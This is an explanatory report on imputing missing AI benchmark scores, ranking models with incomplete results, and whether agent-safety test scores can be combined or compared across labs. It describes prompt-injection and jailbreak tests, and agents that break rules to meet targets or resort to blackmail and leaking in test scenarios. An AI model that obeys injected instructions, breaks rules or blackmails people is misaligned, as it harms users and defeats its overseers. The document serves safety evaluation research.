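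BenchPress turns *r* into a trust probability by grouping hidden scores with similar risk and counting how often the prediction fell within a chosen distance of the true score. If 80% of predictions at some level of risk were within five points, a new prediction with that risk gets a trust probability of 80%.

The intervals come from conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from past errors. BenchPress divides each past error by its risk score *r* and finds the value *q* that 90% of these ratios fall below. The 90% interval is then the prediction plus or minus *q* × *r*. These intervals are about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 50% would typically have a range of about 36% to 64%.

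That is wide, but it can still help an evaluator decide which tests to run. The 20% of predictions with the lowest risk had a median error of 1.83 points, so an evaluator might reasonably skip those tests and spend the money on the rest.

### The cells that labs leave empty

BenchPress was tested only on scores that somebody chose to obtain and publish. The 90% therefore describes published scores hidden at random, which differ from the empty cells. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented. They also found that predictions get worse when the model or the benchmark has few scores, which is where most of the gaps are. In one experiment, cutting the known scores on a benchmark from 20 to five widened the 80% interval from 23 points to 32.

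Missing values are even harder to predict when the values themselves affect whether they are missing. On 42 datasets unrelated to AI testing, MatrixFormer's error was 0.86 standard deviations when values went missing at random and 1.95 when a value's size affected its chance of going missing. Part of this increase arises because the measure divides the error by the spread of the hidden values, which is smaller when they lie mostly at one end. Still, testing a method by hiding scores at random will probably understate its error on results that a developer withheld because they were bad.

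The table uses developers' figures when sources conflict, so any inflation in those figures also carries over to BenchPress's predictions. It is unclear how much of the table this affects, because the paper's text attributes roughly half of the scores to sources outside the model's provider, while its summary of the table attributes about four in five to the provider's own materials.

Differences between harnesses add to the problem because they can move a score by more than five points, which is more than BenchPress's median error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress extrapolates from the public table and does not predict what a controlled re-run would find. If a developer has withheld a bad jailbreak result, BenchPress gives the score one would expect from the published results, which is the impression the developer wanted to leave.

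### One safety column out of 133

Only one benchmark in the table, "Safety (OLMES suite)", is labelled as a safety test. A few others are related to safety. CyberGym tests hacking skill, and five benchmarks test whether a model is truthful or makes things up.

The safety column is also the hardest to predict from another benchmark. Its highest correlation is 0.62, with the programming test HumanEval, while the median benchmark has a highest correlation of 0.97. (Some of the high correlations are based on only five models.) A line fitted to predict safety scores from HumanEval had a median error of 5.8 points on the same models used to fit it, so it would probably do worse on new ones. BenchPress uses all the benchmarks and may do better than a single line. But safety is also among the five benchmarks with the weakest link to the general capability factor, so the other scores provide less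 information for predicting it.

This is only one safety test, and it may be unusual for reasons unrelated to safety. But almost all the evidence that tests are redundant comes from capability tests, and the little evidence from safety tests suggests the opposite. New safety tests will often have few scores and no closely related test, and BenchPress does worst under those conditions.

### Running part of the test

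BenchPress and MatrixFormer predict the target model's score on a benchmark from its scores on other benchmarks, without running any of the predicted benchmark. Another approach is to run the target model on some of the test's questions and predict its results on the rest. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, shows how to do this without relying on the predictions being right.

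CollabEval starts from a grid of models and prompts, with results for many older models. The evaluator runs the target model on a random sample of the prompts, and matrix completion predicts its results on all of them. CollabEval then uses the sample to correct the average prediction:

estimate = average prediction over all prompts + average of (actual − predicted) over the sampled prompts

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and the evaluator runs 100 of them. The predictions average 70% over the whole test and 72% over those 100 prompts, but the model actually scores 60% on the 100. The predictions were 12 points too high on those prompts, so the corrected estimate for the whole test is 70 − 12 = 58%. Keeping the 100 real results and filling in the other 900 with uncorrected predictions would give 68.8%.

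The correction works only if the target model's result on a sampled prompt isn't used to predict that same result, so CollabEval splits the sample into parts and predicts each part without the target model's results on it. If the predictions are useless, a further adjustment gives them little weight and the estimate falls back to the sample average. The confidence interval therefore stays valid for large samples even if the predictions are poor. Naive filling has no such protection, and in the experiments its intervals contained the true score too rarely.

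Predicting scores modestly reduces the testing needed. Fisch and colleagues tried the method on five datasets, covering instruction-following, knowledge, question answering with sources, translation and software repair. When the sample was small, the intervals for a model's score were on average over 20% narrower than those from the sample alone. The method needed about 45% of the prompts to reach the precision that ordinarily takes 60%.

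None of the five is a safety test, and the result may not carry over to one. The method needs older models' results on the same prompts, which may not exist for a new safety test. Its intervals also rely on a normal approximation that works badly when failures are rare, as successful jailbreaks may be. But the evaluator chooses the sample at random and runs it in a single harness, which removes the worry about what a developer withheld.

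The Stanford AIMS Lab runs a contest, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, on how few results are enough to predict the rest. Entrants submit programs that predict how an AI system will do on questions nobody has run it on. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one entry. For each system and benchmark, the program receives between zero and 31 of the system's results and gives a probability of success on the other questions. On some of the benchmarks, "success" means that an attack on the system worked.

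Their formula is simple. If the system succeeded on *s* of *n* questions, the predicted probability is

*p* = (2*m* + *s*) / (2 + *n*)

where *m* is a starting guess based on other benchmarks, which counts as much as two results. With a starting guess of 0.5 and 22 successes out of 31, the prediction is 23/33, or about 70%.

The contest scores each prediction by its squared distance from the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. On a public set of 79 pairings, the entry scored 0.253 with no results from the target benchmark, slightly worse than always answering 0.5. With 31 results, it scored 0.174. Replacing the starting guess with a flat 0.5 barely changed the overall score.

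Some predictions made without a run may still be useful. The formula ignores question difficulty, and for 46 of the 79 pairings it had no usable history for the model, so it started from an average over all systems. A method like BenchPress would use a model's other scores in more detail. But for this simple predictor, 31 results on the benchmark itself were far more useful than a starting guess that Ergun and colleagues had drawn from about 17.7 million results on other benchmarks.

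## The case for comparing models only on tests they share

An evaluator who distrusts predicted scores can leave them out. On this view, a ranking should use only results measured under one protocol, and missing scores should be left blank, so that a model's rank depends only on answers it gave.

One way to compare models on shared tests is for a single evaluator to run every test on every model. Another is to use existing results and compare each pair of models only on tests that both have taken.

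### One evaluator runs everything

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The index is a weighted average of nine evaluations and measures general capability. (The company also has a Cyber Index, which combines three benchmarks of how well agents find and fix security flaws.)

| Category (25% each) | Evaluations and their weights |
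|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Artificial Analysis fixes its test settings in advance. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, is 0 for most models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models may write as much as their developer allows, and other models get up to 16,384 tokens. If a request to a model's server fails, the software retries it up to 30 times, and a person reviews any question that still fails. The company does not publish results spoiled by persistent server failures.

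Artificial Analysis also warns that its GDP.pdf scores are not directly comparable with those from Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, because Surge AI feeds the documents to models in a different way and uses a different judge. When Artificial Analysis changed some of its own judges in August 2026, it moved every published result to the new version. Most models shifted by less than a point on the index, but one gained 2.7.

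Even this protocol fills in some missing results. On GDP.pdf, errors and missing attempts count as zero, and the company labels some of its published figures "Estimate". A zero counts against a model on a test of general capability, but on a test of dangerous capability it would make the model look as safe as possible.

### Comparing models in pairs

IRT treats a question as a model's opponent. The Bradley–Terry model, an older method from statistics, makes the opponent another model. If A and B have strengths *s*_A and *s*_B, then

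P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B)

where θ is the logarithm of strength. As in IRT, σ is the logistic function and the fit maximizes the likelihood of the observed results.

The wins can come from people choosing between two answers, or from an ordinary test, as in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025). On a test, each question produces a comparison for every pair of models, so ten models give 45 comparisons per question. If both models in a pair are right, or both wrong, the analyst can record a tie and give each half a win, as *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) does for tied votes.

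When two models are compared only on questions they both answered, neither gains by taking an easier test. A question that only one of them answered adds nothing to their comparison. A single evaluator can also use pairwise comparison. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses a variant of Bradley–Terry for AA-Briefcase, where judges compare two models' work on the same task.

A Bradley–Terry ranking also includes pairs of models that were never compared directly. If A's odds of beating C are 3 to 1 and C's odds of beating B are 2 to 1, the formula multiplies them to predict that A's odds of beating B are 6 to 1. Like a fitted ability scale, this prediction assumes that one number describes each model.

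Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, sets a stricter rule. The analyst first states which kinds of task the comparison is meant to cover. If either agent has no runs on any of them, the comparison is "unsupported" and has no winner unless the analyst narrows the question. Otherwise, an agent wins only if the interval for the difference excludes zero and the difference is at least two percentage points.

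Huang applied this rule to the ten highest-ranked entries on SWE-bench Verified, which form 45 pairs. Only five pairs had a stable winner. In one pair, the winner depended on how much weight each kind of task received, and the other 39 were too close to call. Two of the top entries solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the 500 problems, a difference of two problems. When Huang used intervals wide enough to cover all 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

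So comparing models on identical tests is not enough to rank them. It leaves 39 pairs undecided, which someone choosing a model may find unhelpful, but the published ranking ordered those pairs without support from the data.

### Ranking models when a score is missing

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for ranking all the models when some scores are missing. It uses only the order of the scores on each test, not their size. In this invented example, nobody has run Model B on the second test.

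| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Rank on test 1 | Average rank on test 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 30 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Model B | 60 | ? | 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Model C | 50 | 45 | 3 | 1.33 | 4.33 |

The first step is to turn each test's results into a ranking. Test 1 gives the order A, B, C. Test 2 gives only a partial ranking, with C ahead of A.

The second step is to list every complete ranking that keeps C ahead of A. B can go in any of three places:

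- B, C, A
- C, B, A
- C, A, B

The method treats these orderings as equally likely and averages each model's rank across them. C comes first twice and second once, for an average rank of 4/3. A comes third twice and second once, for an average of 8/3. B's average is 2.

The last step is the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each candidate's ranks and puts the lowest total first. *What are the best systems?* (2022) had used it for complete tables. Here it gives the order A, B, C. Averaging the available scores would have put B first with 60, ahead of A with 55, although A beat B on the only test they share.

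Listing the rankings soon becomes impractical, since ten models have about 3.6 million possible orders. Himmi and colleagues derive a formula that avoids the listing. The average ranks can also be calculated directly. If *k* of *n* models took a test, the model that came *r*-th among them gets an average rank of *r*(*n* + 1)/(*k* + 1), and every model that skipped the test gets (*n* + 1)/2, the middle of the ranking.

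This method therefore also fills gaps, but with ranks instead of scores, and Himmi and colleagues themselves call it imputation. B is ahead of A in two of the three possible rankings for test 2, so the method in effect gives B 2-to-1 odds of beating A on a test that B never took.

The result depends on the filling rule. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) describes a rule that gives unranked candidates the average of the places below the ranked ones. B would then come third on test 2, and the totals would be 3 for A, 4 for C and 5 for B, which puts C ahead of B.

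The Kemeny–Young method can produce a full ranking without imputing missing results. It looks for the order that contradicts the fewest observed results. In the example, that order is A, B, C, which contradicts only C's win over A on test 2. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes Kemeny–Young as more robust to incomplete rankings than a related method that discards them.

### How well the rank method works

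Himmi and colleagues tested their method on language-processing benchmarks. Some of their data had one score per system on each task, including scores for 105 systems on the nine tasks of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They also collected scores on individual items from translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks, expanding an earlier collection from 250,000 scores to over 131 million.

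They removed scores at random and measured how much the ranking changed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The rank method stayed closer to its original order than averaging the remaining scores did, by more than ten points of τ (counting a perfect match as 100). The two methods often produced different winners, agreeing on the best system only 10% of the time on GLUE and 52% of the time on GEM, a text-generation benchmark.

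This test compares each method's ranking of the incomplete table with its own ranking of the full table, so it measures whether the ranking is stable, not whether it is right. The results were also missing at random, which is the easiest kind of gap to handle.

One of their examples shows both the strength of the rank method and its main weakness. They took ten models with scores in four categories of XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, and deleted 18 of the 40 scores. Averaging each model's remaining scores puts M7 first, though its only score left is a 92.6 in a category where most scores are high and two other models beat it. The rank method puts M0 first, which is much more sensible because M0 has the best score in all three categories where it has a score.

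But the rank method also puts M5 sixth, ahead of several models that have scores, even though M5 has none. Himmi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not rank such a model consistently. They also warn that a ranking can mislead if a system is poor at one task and its score for that task is missing. This is a serious problem for safety tests. The method gives a model a middle rank on any test with a missing result, so a developer whose model would finish in the bottom half on resistance to jailbreaks gets a better rank by withholding that result.

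Himmi and colleagues suggest intervals as a safeguard. If two models have met *z* times, the margin around one model's share of the wins is

√(−ln δ / 2*z*)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 10% and nine tests, the margin is 0.36, so a model must win at least eight of the nine to be clearly ahead. With 500 questions the margin is 0.05, and winning 55% is enough. Results on individual questions therefore matter a great deal to anyone who wants to compare models this way, and many public tables don't include them.

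### What strictness costs

Few models have taken every test. If each model had a 90% chance of having a result on each of nine tests, independently, only 39% of models would have all nine. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), which calculates how uncertain a model's rank is, assumes that every model has a result on every test and refers readers with incomplete data to Bradley–Terry. In the XTREME example, only two of the ten models keep all four scores. A rule that ranks only models with all four scores would drop M0, even though M0 beats those two models in every category it shares with them.

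Supporters can reply that this is an argument for comparing models in pairs, which would keep M0's wins. A single evaluator can also fill a gap by running the missing test, but only if it has the money and access. This would also prevent a developer from hiding a bad result.

A common protocol can also put some models at a disadvantage. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, of which 272 include an image. Artificial Analysis gives models that can't process images only the text and grades them on all 1,000. A text-only model that got half of the other questions right and none of the image questions would score 36% instead of 50%, which would lower its index score by about 1.4 points. That is more than the one-point lead Claude Opus 5.5 had over GPT-6 Astra at the launch of version 5.

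Whether this is unfair depends on what the ranking is for. A user with images to process should want the lower score. Huang argues that a leaderboard score describes a whole configuration, including the tools and budget, so a claim about the model alone needs more evidence. Artificial Analysis also makes some exceptions, such as using a different temperature if the developer recommends one.

Artificial Analysis notes that its scores may be lower if every available server for a closed model blocks a question, but considers the effect immaterial for its index. The effect could be large on a safety test that measures hacking ability. A low score would then reflect the provider's filters, and an evaluator who wanted to measure the model's underlying skill would have to switch them off, as CAISI did for GPT-5.5.

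Pairwise results can also form a cycle, in which A beats B on one test, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third. No ranking fits all three results. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns that simple win counts often produce unstable or incoherent rankings because nothing forces the comparisons to agree with one another. Bradley–Terry makes them consistent, but it hides the cycle here. Because each model has one win, it gives all three equal strength and predicts a 50% chance for every pair.

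I would expect a supporter of strict comparison to welcome the cycle as a finding, since it suggests that the tests measure different things.

 

Even without a cycle, a single ranking can hide disagreement. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) studied votes from LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. They found that a Bradley–Terry ranking can keep a model out of the top places even though a sizeable group of users prefers it to the models ranked there.

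Even when every model has taken every test, their ranking still depends on how the scores are combined. *Position* (2026) ranked 54 models that had all taken the same ten tests, once by average score and once by a rule that emphasizes each model's weakest results. No model appeared in the top five of both rankings.

Finally, the tests that models share may be the easy ones. Old, cheap tests have the most results, and the best models now get nearly everything on them right. Pairwise comparisons on these tests produce mostly ties, which make the models look more alike than they are. New tests don't stay hard for long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be difficult for AI.

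An evaluator who runs all the tests can replace the easy ones. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because the best models had saturated it. From CritPt v2, a physics test, it removed the 30 of 70 problems that seven frontier models solved on all five attempts. Those problems could still separate weaker models. A model that solved only those 30 would score 43% on the full test and zero on the remaining 40.

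Replacing tests also makes new scores hard to compare with older ones. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

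## The case for leaving safety scores unmerged

Artificial Analysis can average nine capability tests because a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. Results on different safety tests may not be related in this way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an unsafe score of only 4% on a test of harmful tasks, but obeyed an attacker's hidden instructions 100% of the time on another test. The average, 52%, describes neither behaviour. A model that scored 52% on both tests would have the same average but need different precautions.

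One argument for keeping safety scores separate is that the tests measure different things. In a refusal test, the user asks for something harmful. In a hijacking test (also called prompt injection), the user is innocent, but an attacker has hidden instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. In a test of conduct, nobody asks for harm, and the evaluator checks whether an agent breaks rules anyway, for example to meet a sales target. Training a model to refuse its users' harmful requests doesn't necessarily make it ignore an attacker's instructions.

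An average also fixes how much a gain on one score offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, ten more points for refusal make up for ten fewer for resistance to hijacking. That trade-off makes little sense for a company whose agent will read customers' emails.

### Three tests on the same models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one agent-safety score can stand in for another when a developer chooses between models. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, of which 18 had valid scores on all three of the main tests:

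- R-Judge shows the model records of agents' actions and asks whether each record is unsafe.
- InjecAgent hides an attacker's instructions in the output of the tools that the model uses.
- AgentHarm asks the model to carry out harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each task it completes.

Four of the 18 models show how much the results differ. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The R-Judge column gives the share of harmless records that the model recognized as harmless.

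| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. Across the models, the rank correlation was +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Random error from the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the disagreement between tests, because when Wang and colleagues split each test in half, the two halves correlated at 0.93 or more.

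The scoring rules explain some of it. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well through incompetence. R-Judge's official score is F1, and a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the safety scores contain information beyond general capability. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge, and removed the part of each ranking that capability could predict. They then correlated what was left with three outcomes from other tests: success at customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks.

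Of the nine correlations, eight were between −0.23 and +0.37 and could easily be due to chance. The ninth, between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, was +0.72. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so one would expect them to correlate. The other eight pairs could still be moderately associated. With 18 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones.

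### Two missing models and one wide interval

The +0.72 has a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97 and is based on 19 models. Two more models, Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B, had capability and jailbreak results but no usable AgentHarm score. AgentHarm requires tool calling, and neither model produced a valid run. For Command-R, the saved record doesn't show whether the model or the connection to it failed.

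Wang and colleagues left both models out of the main result, then tested how much the omission mattered by trying every pair of AgentHarm scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The correlation stayed positive, between +0.46 and +0.78. But when they gave both models a safety score of 0.90, the interval was −0.22 to +0.90, which includes zero.

A score of 0.90 would put both models at the top of the AgentHarm ranking. The correlation then falls to +0.46, which implies that the two did worse on the jailbreak test than that rank would predict. The interval also widens, because Wang and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly drawing developers at random, with replacement, and recalculating the correlation each time. Command-R is the only model from its developer, Cohere, so a draw that includes Cohere three times counts Command-R's imputed score three times.

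The optimistic filling rule is plausible. Since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, a model that cannot operate the tools would score near 1. An analyst could treat the failed runs as technical faults and leave the cells empty, or treat them as harmless behaviour and fill in a high score, and this choice determines whether the interval excludes zero.

InjecAgent has the same problem within single scores. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid answer on only 116 of 300 items. It resisted 32% of the attacks on those items, but its score would be 12% if every invalid answer counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. More capable models gave more valid answers, so the missing results are not random.

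### Four rankings with almost no agreement

Li and colleagues compared 12 newer models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, a second hijacking test called AgentDojo, and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules under pressure to meet targets. They ran the first three themselves and took the ODCV-Bench results from that benchmark's release.

Li and colleagues measured how closely the four tests' rankings agreed using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every test ranks the models in the same order. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average. They report a *W* of 0.10, and chance alone would produce at least that much agreement 94% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the worst scores on AgentHarm (74% unsafe) and ODCV-Bench (67%) but the best on AgentDojo (40%). Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench (12%), but every AgentDojo attack succeeded against it and GPT-5.4.

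The table is missing one score because Llama 4 Maverick's provider kept limiting the rate of requests, so the model never completed AgentHarm. *W* requires a full table, so Li and colleagues calculated it from the other 11 models. For correlations between two tests, they used pairwise deletion, which keeps every model that has both scores, so correlations involving AgentHarm cover 11 models and the rest cover 12.

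Dropping Llama 4 Maverick removed nearly all the information in InjecAgent. Maverick fell for 42% of the attacks, Grok 4.20 for one in 50, and the other ten models for none. *W* therefore includes a test on which ten of 11 models are tied, and the result depends on how the analyst handles ties. Recalculating *W* from the published scores, with tied models sharing an average rank, gives about 0.19. This is still below 0.25, so the conclusion holds, but the evidence comes almost entirely from three tests.

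The strongest correlation between any two tests was negative (−0.53, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench) and was not significant after correction for the six comparisons. Even the two hijacking tests gave very different results. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack on InjecAgent and none on AgentDojo. "Resistance to hijacking" may therefore be too broad a label for one score.

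### Tiers that survive reweighting

The best evidence for a combined score comes from *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that ran 46 tests on 121 models with the same settings. It grouped the results into nine areas, including privacy, resistance to jailbreaks and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). A model's overall score is the plain average of its nine area scores.

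To check whether equal weights matter, they drew 10,000 random sets of weights and re-ranked the models with each. The new rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.775 with the original. One of the original top four models ranked first in 82% of the draws. A reader who wants to know roughly which models are strong or weak can therefore use the average without worrying much about the weights.

The order near the top is less stable. Eight models came first in at least one draw, and on average only 67% of the original top five stayed there. Deniz and colleagues also ranked the best 15 models under six sets of priorities, such as those of a hospital, or of a company that wants a coding assistant. On average, 27% of model pairs swapped order between two such rankings. GPT-4o came first for research use and fourteenth for coding.

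Some of the stability across random weights is automatic, because any two weighted averages use the same nine scores. If those scores were unrelated and equally spread out, random weights would still give a τ of about 0.55. The observed τ of 0.775 is well above that, so the areas have something in common. For example, resistance to adversarial wording correlates at 0.75 with robustness to unusual styles of text.

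Other areas have little in common. Privacy's correlations with the other eight areas average only 0.13 in absolute value, and models that resist jailbreaks better tend to refuse more harmless requests (a correlation of −0.39 between the two scores). Deniz and colleagues conclude that no single ranking is enough. Their nine areas also leave out hijacking and agent behavior, so the stable tiers don't show that a single score could cover those too.

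### The reply from those who fit latent traits

People who fit latent traits can accept all these correlations and reply that safety is several traits rather than one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fits a separate ability scale to each of eight benchmarks, then looks for a smaller number of underlying traits, called factors, that explain the abilities. This part of the analysis used 134 models.

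A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly. Three factors explained 77%:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third refusal test. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, sits at the opposite end.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlated at 0.01, so one doesn't help predict the other. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both measure refusal, correlated at 0.89, and each correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal. A plain average of the eight benchmarks would count refusal several times and partly cancel it with the over-refusal score. The paper therefore recommends reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the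 weights in any combined score.

The factors don't always match what the tests are meant to measure. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are both refusal tests, but neither belongs to the refusal factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight tests that the researchers graded by matching strings of text, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect the grading method. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) separates the effects of prompts and scorers by crossing them.

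The evidence for a single trait is stronger when only refusal is measured. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed answers to MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and found one dominant dimension, about seven times as strong as the next. The paper concludes that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through one shared mechanism.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) disagree, at least about HarmBench, in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They used results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that reports one average over five safety benchmarks. Their best statistical model with one trait gave a typical probability of 72% to answers it had not seen, and one with three traits gave 77%. The three traits covered direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright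 trait was the most distinct, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the AI model memorized it.

Without the copyright questions, adding a second trait improved the predictions only from about 75% to 76%. Refusal of dangerous requests therefore looks close enough to a single trait for many practical purposes.

It also seems safe to estimate a model's score on a refusal test from part of the test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover the HarmBench ranking with a correlation above 0.9. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) got similar savings on other safety tests. But they fitted each test separately and called validity across benchmarks "ill-posed", because the tests target different kinds of harm.

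### How correlation limits imputation

Suppose an analyst wants to fill in a missing score *y* using a model's score *x* on another test. If the two tests have a correlation of *r*, the best straight-line prediction is

*ŷ* = *ȳ* + *r* (*s*_y / *s*_x)(*x* − *x̄*)

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the column averages and *s*_x and *s*_y are the standard deviations. The prediction explains a share *r*² of the variance in *y*. The remaining error has a standard deviation of

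*s*_y √(1 − *r*²)

If *r* is zero, the prediction is just the column average and the error is *s*_y. The next table assumes a column with a standard deviation of 20 points and applies correlations of the sizes found in these studies. (Some are rank correlations, so the errors are approximate.)

| Tests | Correlation | Variance explained | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (column average) | 0 | 0% | 20.0 |
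| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 0.02 | under 0.1% | 20.0 |
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 0.30 | 9% | 19.1 |
| AgentHarm and jailbreaks, adjusted for capability | 0.72 | 52% | 13.9 |
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 79% | 9.1 |

Suppose a column averages 60 and a model scored one standard deviation above average on the other test. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.30, the model's imputed score is 66, with a 95% range from about 29 to the top of the scale. Entering the column average of 60 would have been almost as accurate. For imputation to halve the error from entering the average, the correlation would have to be 0.87.

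These errors would also be larger in practice, because the analyst doesn't know the true correlation and has to estimate the line from a few models. If the scores follow a normal distribution and *n* models have both results, the line predicts a new model's score better than the column average does only if *r*² is greater than 1/(*n* − 2). With 18 models, that means a true correlation above 0.25. At the correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, the imputed score would usually be worse than the average.

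Using several tests helps somewhat. Three tests that are uncorrelated with each other, but each correlate at 0.30 with the missing one, together explain 27% of its variance and reduce the error from 20 points to about 17. Multiple imputation would represent the remaining uncertainty but not remove it.

Weak predictions also miss extreme results. If Llama 4 Maverick had been missing its InjecAgent score instead of its AgentHarm score, filling the gap with the column average would have given an attack success rate of about 0.2%, when the measured rate was 42%. Any method that learns from the other 11 models' InjecAgent scores would have been unlikely to predict a rate that high, since none of those scores exceeded 2%.

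### What would settle the question

The existing data make precise imputation between some of these tests unlikely. The +0.30 correlation between R-Judge and InjecAgent came from 21 models, and the upper end of its standard 95% interval is about 0.65, well below 0.87. That interval treats the models as independent, but models from one developer often share training methods. Correlations from small samples can also be misleading, as when Wang and colleagues first found −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm on seven models, then +0.02 on 18.

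A better study would run at least two tests each of refusal, hijacking and conduct on the same models, with one harness and fixed judges. It would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and more if many came from the same developers. It should also run each test twice to measure how much of any disagreement is noise, and set rules in advance for invalid answers and failed runs. Deniz and colleagues have shown that testing 121 models under one set-up is feasible, although agent tests cost more.

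The most informative analysis would compare correlations within a type of test with correlations across types, before and after adjusting for capability. Researchers could then hide one developer's scores at a time and check whether imputation predicts them more accurately than the column average does. If refusal scores predicted hijacking scores with half the column average's error, using them to fill in missing hijacking scores would be defensible. If tests of the same type agreed but tests of different types didn't, evaluators should report one score per type. If even two hijacking tests ranked the models differently, as InjecAgent and AgentDojo did for Li and colleagues, each test would need its own column.

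## When scores from different labs, harnesses and judges can be compared

Scores on the same safety test aren't necessarily comparable, even when the test has its own column. One lab may have used a basic harness and a strict judge, and another a tuned harness and a lenient judge. The scores are comparable only if a given difference between them means the same thing across labs, harnesses and judges. Exam boards have worked on this problem for about a century because they keep writing new versions of their tests and need a score of 600 to mean the same on each.

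### Prediction, alignment and equating

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes three ways to link a score *x* on one test to a score *y* on another. Prediction uses the straight-line formula from the previous section to give the best guess at *y*. Scale alignment leaves the correlation *r* out of that formula, so the converted scores have the same average and spread as the real scores on the second test. Equating is scale alignment between two tests so alike that either score can replace the other for any purpose.

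Suppose the first test has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the second has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, and they correlate at 0.6. A model that scores 70 on the first test gets an aligned score of 90 on the second but a predicted score of 78. Aligning the 90 back to the first test returns 70, while predicting back from 78 gives about 57, because each prediction pulls the score towards the average.

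Alignment gives a result for any two tests, even unrelated ones. If an analyst uses an aligned score as a prediction, the typical error is *s*_y √(2(1 − *r*)). This is larger than the error from entering the column average whenever the correlation *r* is below 0.5, and is half as large only when *r* reaches 0.875. At the correlation of 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, an aligned score's error would be 18% larger than the column average's.

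### The conditions for equating

Moses's list of conditions builds on Holland and Dorans (2006), in *Linking and Equating*. The table translates each one into AI terms.

| Condition | What it means for two AI test results |
|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests |
| Same conditions | The harness, budget, safeguard settings and judge match |
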